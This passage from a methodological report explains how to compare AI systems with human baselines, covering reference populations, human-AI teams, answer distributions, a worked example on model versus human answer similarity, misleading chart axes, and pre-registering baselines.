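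6. State the result in its raw unit and in human standard deviations or percentiles. The raw unit lets others check the calculation, and the human unit shows whether the difference is large compared with the differences between people.
7. Show at least one other reasonable baseline, preferably the one a critic would choose.
8. Say whether the direction of the result changes. Many readers will remember only the direction.

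To compare an AI with people in general, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. That is a sensible default, but a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool needs to know how the tool compares with doctors. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, doesn't specify which people to test, but it requires a company to report how many it tested, their qualifications, how it recruited them, and any differences between their test and the AI's.

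The decision often concerns people who will work with AI. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that contests between AI and people push developers towards replacing workers, and that researchers should measure how much better people do with AI's help. They suggest starting with real software problems and comparing four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working together in real time, and a person and an AI handing work back and forth.

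A report should include results for the humans alone and the AI alone, because comparing the team with each can support opposite conclusions. Suppose programmers alone fix 50% of the problems, the AI alone fixes 70%, and the two together fix 60%. The team does 10 points better than the programmers alone but 10 points worse than the AI alone. This could happen in practice. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which making an AI more accurate could make the team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be right.

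Showing the whole distribution matters most when a question has no single right answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people rate, from 0 to 100, the possible answers to 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, mostly on moral and social judgement. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The official answer for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but people rated the remark's supportiveness at 69 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.

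A model that gave every official answer would score 100% and look superhuman next to the human score of 69.7%, although it would disagree with most people about that remark. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. They exclude subjects such as theorem proving, where there is no reason to copy people's mistakes. The distribution of people's answers is still useful there, because it shows how many people the model beats. In any subject, a wide spread may only mean that people understood the question differently, so researchers should check the wording before treating the spread as real disagreement.

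### The standard applied to one claim

The table uses the multilingual study by Davey and colleagues to apply the standard to the claim that pairs of models give more similar answers than pairs of people do.

| What to state | For this claim |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision | Two models' answers to an open-ended question are more alike than two people's. This matters to someone who might consult several models in place of several people. |
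| Reference population and date | OpenAssistant volunteers, about three per prompt, who wrote their answers after ChatGPT was in wide use |
| Like with like | Two models against two people on the same 390 prompts, but the models' answers were about four times as long |
| Null comparison | A gap of zero. The measured gap was 0.093 (95% interval 0.078 to 0.108). |
| Human distribution | Mean similarity 0.657. Three answers per prompt are too few to show the spread for any one prompt. |
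| Raw unit and human scale | Cosine similarity of 0.750 for models and 0.657 for people. Of 253 pairs of models, 245 (97%) were above the human mean. |
| Another baseline | People in each of the 13 languages separately |
| Does the direction change? | Only in Basque, where two people's answers were more alike |

The human-scale row is the hardest to fill in because converting the gap to human standard deviations would require the similarity of each pair of people, not just the mean. The 97% is a substitute, but it doesn't show how many pairs of people are as alike as a typical pair of models.

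An interval this narrow from 390 prompts implies that the gap varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. If the variation follows a bell curve, people's answers were more alike than the models' on about a quarter of the prompts. Some of that variation is noise from having so few human answers. Still, the claim is about an average, and it would be wrong to say that models answer every question more uniformly than people do.

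The interval in the table treats the 13 languages as fixed. When Davey and colleagues also allowed for the chance that other languages would have given a different result, the interval widened to 0.055–0.126. This wider interval is better for a claim about languages in general, and it still excludes zero.

### Rules for charts

A chart's axis should include the baseline, and its range should reflect the size of difference that matters for the decision. Starting at zero doesn't guarantee this. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart of global temperatures, tweeted by the *National Review*, on which the warming is almost invisible because the axis starts at 0 °F. Bar charts are misleading when the axis doesn't start at zero, because people read the length of the bars. For differences that need a shorter axis, *Introducing hat graphs* recommends a type of graph without full-length bars. Plain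 dots would also work.

People differ in how easily a cut axis misleads them. In *Misleading graphs in context*, a randomised experiment with a representative US sample, cutting the axis of a line graph changed people's estimates of percentages, but that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how well people read graphs. People's judgements depended more on the story that came with the graph than on the axis. Correll and colleagues found a stronger effect, and a public chart also has to work for people who read graphs poorly. *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* reports that many vocational students noticed that a bar chart's axis didn't start at zero, but concluded nothing from it. A designer who cuts an axis should therefore also state the difference in words.

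Logarithmic axes cause larger errors. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an April 2020 experiment in which 2,074 US residents saw a chart of COVID-19 deaths with either a linear or a logarithmic axis, assigned at random. The published coefficients imply that about 84% of people with the linear axis correctly identified in which of two periods deaths had increased more, compared with 41% of people with the logarithmic axis. With an invented disease, which nobody had prior knowledge of, the figures were 92% and 10%. People with the linear axis also made somewhat better predictions of total deaths a week later.

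However, the question favoured the linear axis because it asked about the number of extra deaths, which a linear axis shows directly. A logarithmic axis shows percentage growth, so people might have done better with it if the question had been whether growth was slowing down. The experiment is a good reason not to use a logarithmic axis alone when readers care about absolute amounts, such as how many hours of work an AI can do. A designer can put a linear version beside it or write the amounts next to the points.

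There is less evidence that the axis changes people's opinions. Romano and colleagues report effects on policy preferences, such as how long businesses should stay closed, but the effects were significant only after the researchers adjusted for other variables. Those variables included answers to the comprehension questions, which the axis had affected, so the adjustment could have created or distorted the effects. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* describes a similar experiment with 2,500 Canadians in which the axis did not affect support for confinement.

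The label on a "human" line in a chart should state who the people were, when they took the test and whether the line marks their average or their best result. For Kang and colleagues' image questions, the line could be at 67% or 81%. A shaded band or a dot for each person would show the spread. *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics* cites research in which one in five people mistook the top of a bar showing an average for the highest value in the data. Anyone who makes that mistake will think that a model above the human bar scored higher than every person tested.

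A report that includes a two-dimensional projection, such as the chart of time metaphors, should state the share of variance it shows and give a measure of distance calculated from all the dimensions. In Davey and colleagues' projections, each axis accounts for only 5% to 10% of the variance. Each chart also combines 30 different prompts, so it can't show whether models' answers to the same prompt are more alike than people's. Davey and colleagues acknowledge this and test the gap separately. A projection can suggest patterns to check, but it is poor evidence of how similar two groups are.

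### Costs, convenient baselines and the wish for one number

Human baselines are slow and expensive to collect. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* found that reliable results often require more than ten raters per question, rather than the usual one to five. The number needed depends on the claim. Three answers per prompt were enough for Davey and colleagues to estimate an average over hundreds of prompts, but measuring how much people disagree on one question takes many more.

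Kulveit and colleagues suggest saving money by screening models with cheap solo tests, using simulated people during development, and testing with real participants when systems are close to release. They accept that simulated people probably have too few human biases and vary too little. Simulated people are therefore a bad source for the human distribution that a model is compared with. Sharing data is a better way to save money. Kang and colleagues plan to release their participants' responses and the experiment itself, so other researchers can repeat it when the baseline becomes outdated.

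The objection about cost also doesn't apply to most of the standard, since naming the claim, the population and the date costs nothing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a company without a human baseline to explain why and provide another reference point. A researcher without a human baseline can still publish a comparison between models, but shouldn't call any of them superhuman.

A more serious worry is that a researcher who can choose among many baselines will choose a convenient one. Trying several baselines gives a model more chances to win by luck, as repeated entries do on ForecastBench. If the baselines are different kinds of people, the researcher can find a win without luck, since a model that loses to specialists may easily beat online workers.

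Researchers can fix the main baseline before seeing any results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes questions about which hypotheses and analyses authors planned in advance and how they dealt with multiple comparisons. In their re-analysis of the Hivemind paper, Schaeffer and colleagues fixed their twelve topics before collecting any answers, so they could not have used the results to pick eleven other topics that made answers about time look unusually repetitive.

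A baseline fixed in advance can still be a bad one. A developer could commit to comparing models with people who get an 80-millisecond glimpse, correctly expecting most models to win. Stating the decision the comparison is meant to inform helps expose this problem, because hardly any real job gives people only 80 milliseconds to look at something. A plan also binds a company only if outsiders can see it, since a company that tests its models in private can drop an inconvenient plan along with the result.

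A strict plan can also stop researchers from correcting a mistake. If people do badly on V\* because they can't see the details, researchers should add a baseline in which people can zoom in, even if they didn't plan one. They should still publish the planned comparison and label the new one as an addition, so that readers can use the added result but give it less weight. In its laboratory trial, for example, Active Site's team described its analysis of all five tasks as unplanned.

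Authors can give readers the single number they want if they state the baseline in the same sentence. A score of 76.6 on ForecastBench's market questions means little without the 72.3 that copying the market price would score. For the multilingual study, an author could give the average similarity for models alongside the average for people, and add that the order of the two was the same in every language except Basque.

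A single percentage would be shorter, but it would depend on which value is treated as zero, as the percentage gaps between leading models' scores do. The models' figure is 14% higher than the people's when measured from 0, and 17% higher when measured from about 0.11, the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts.
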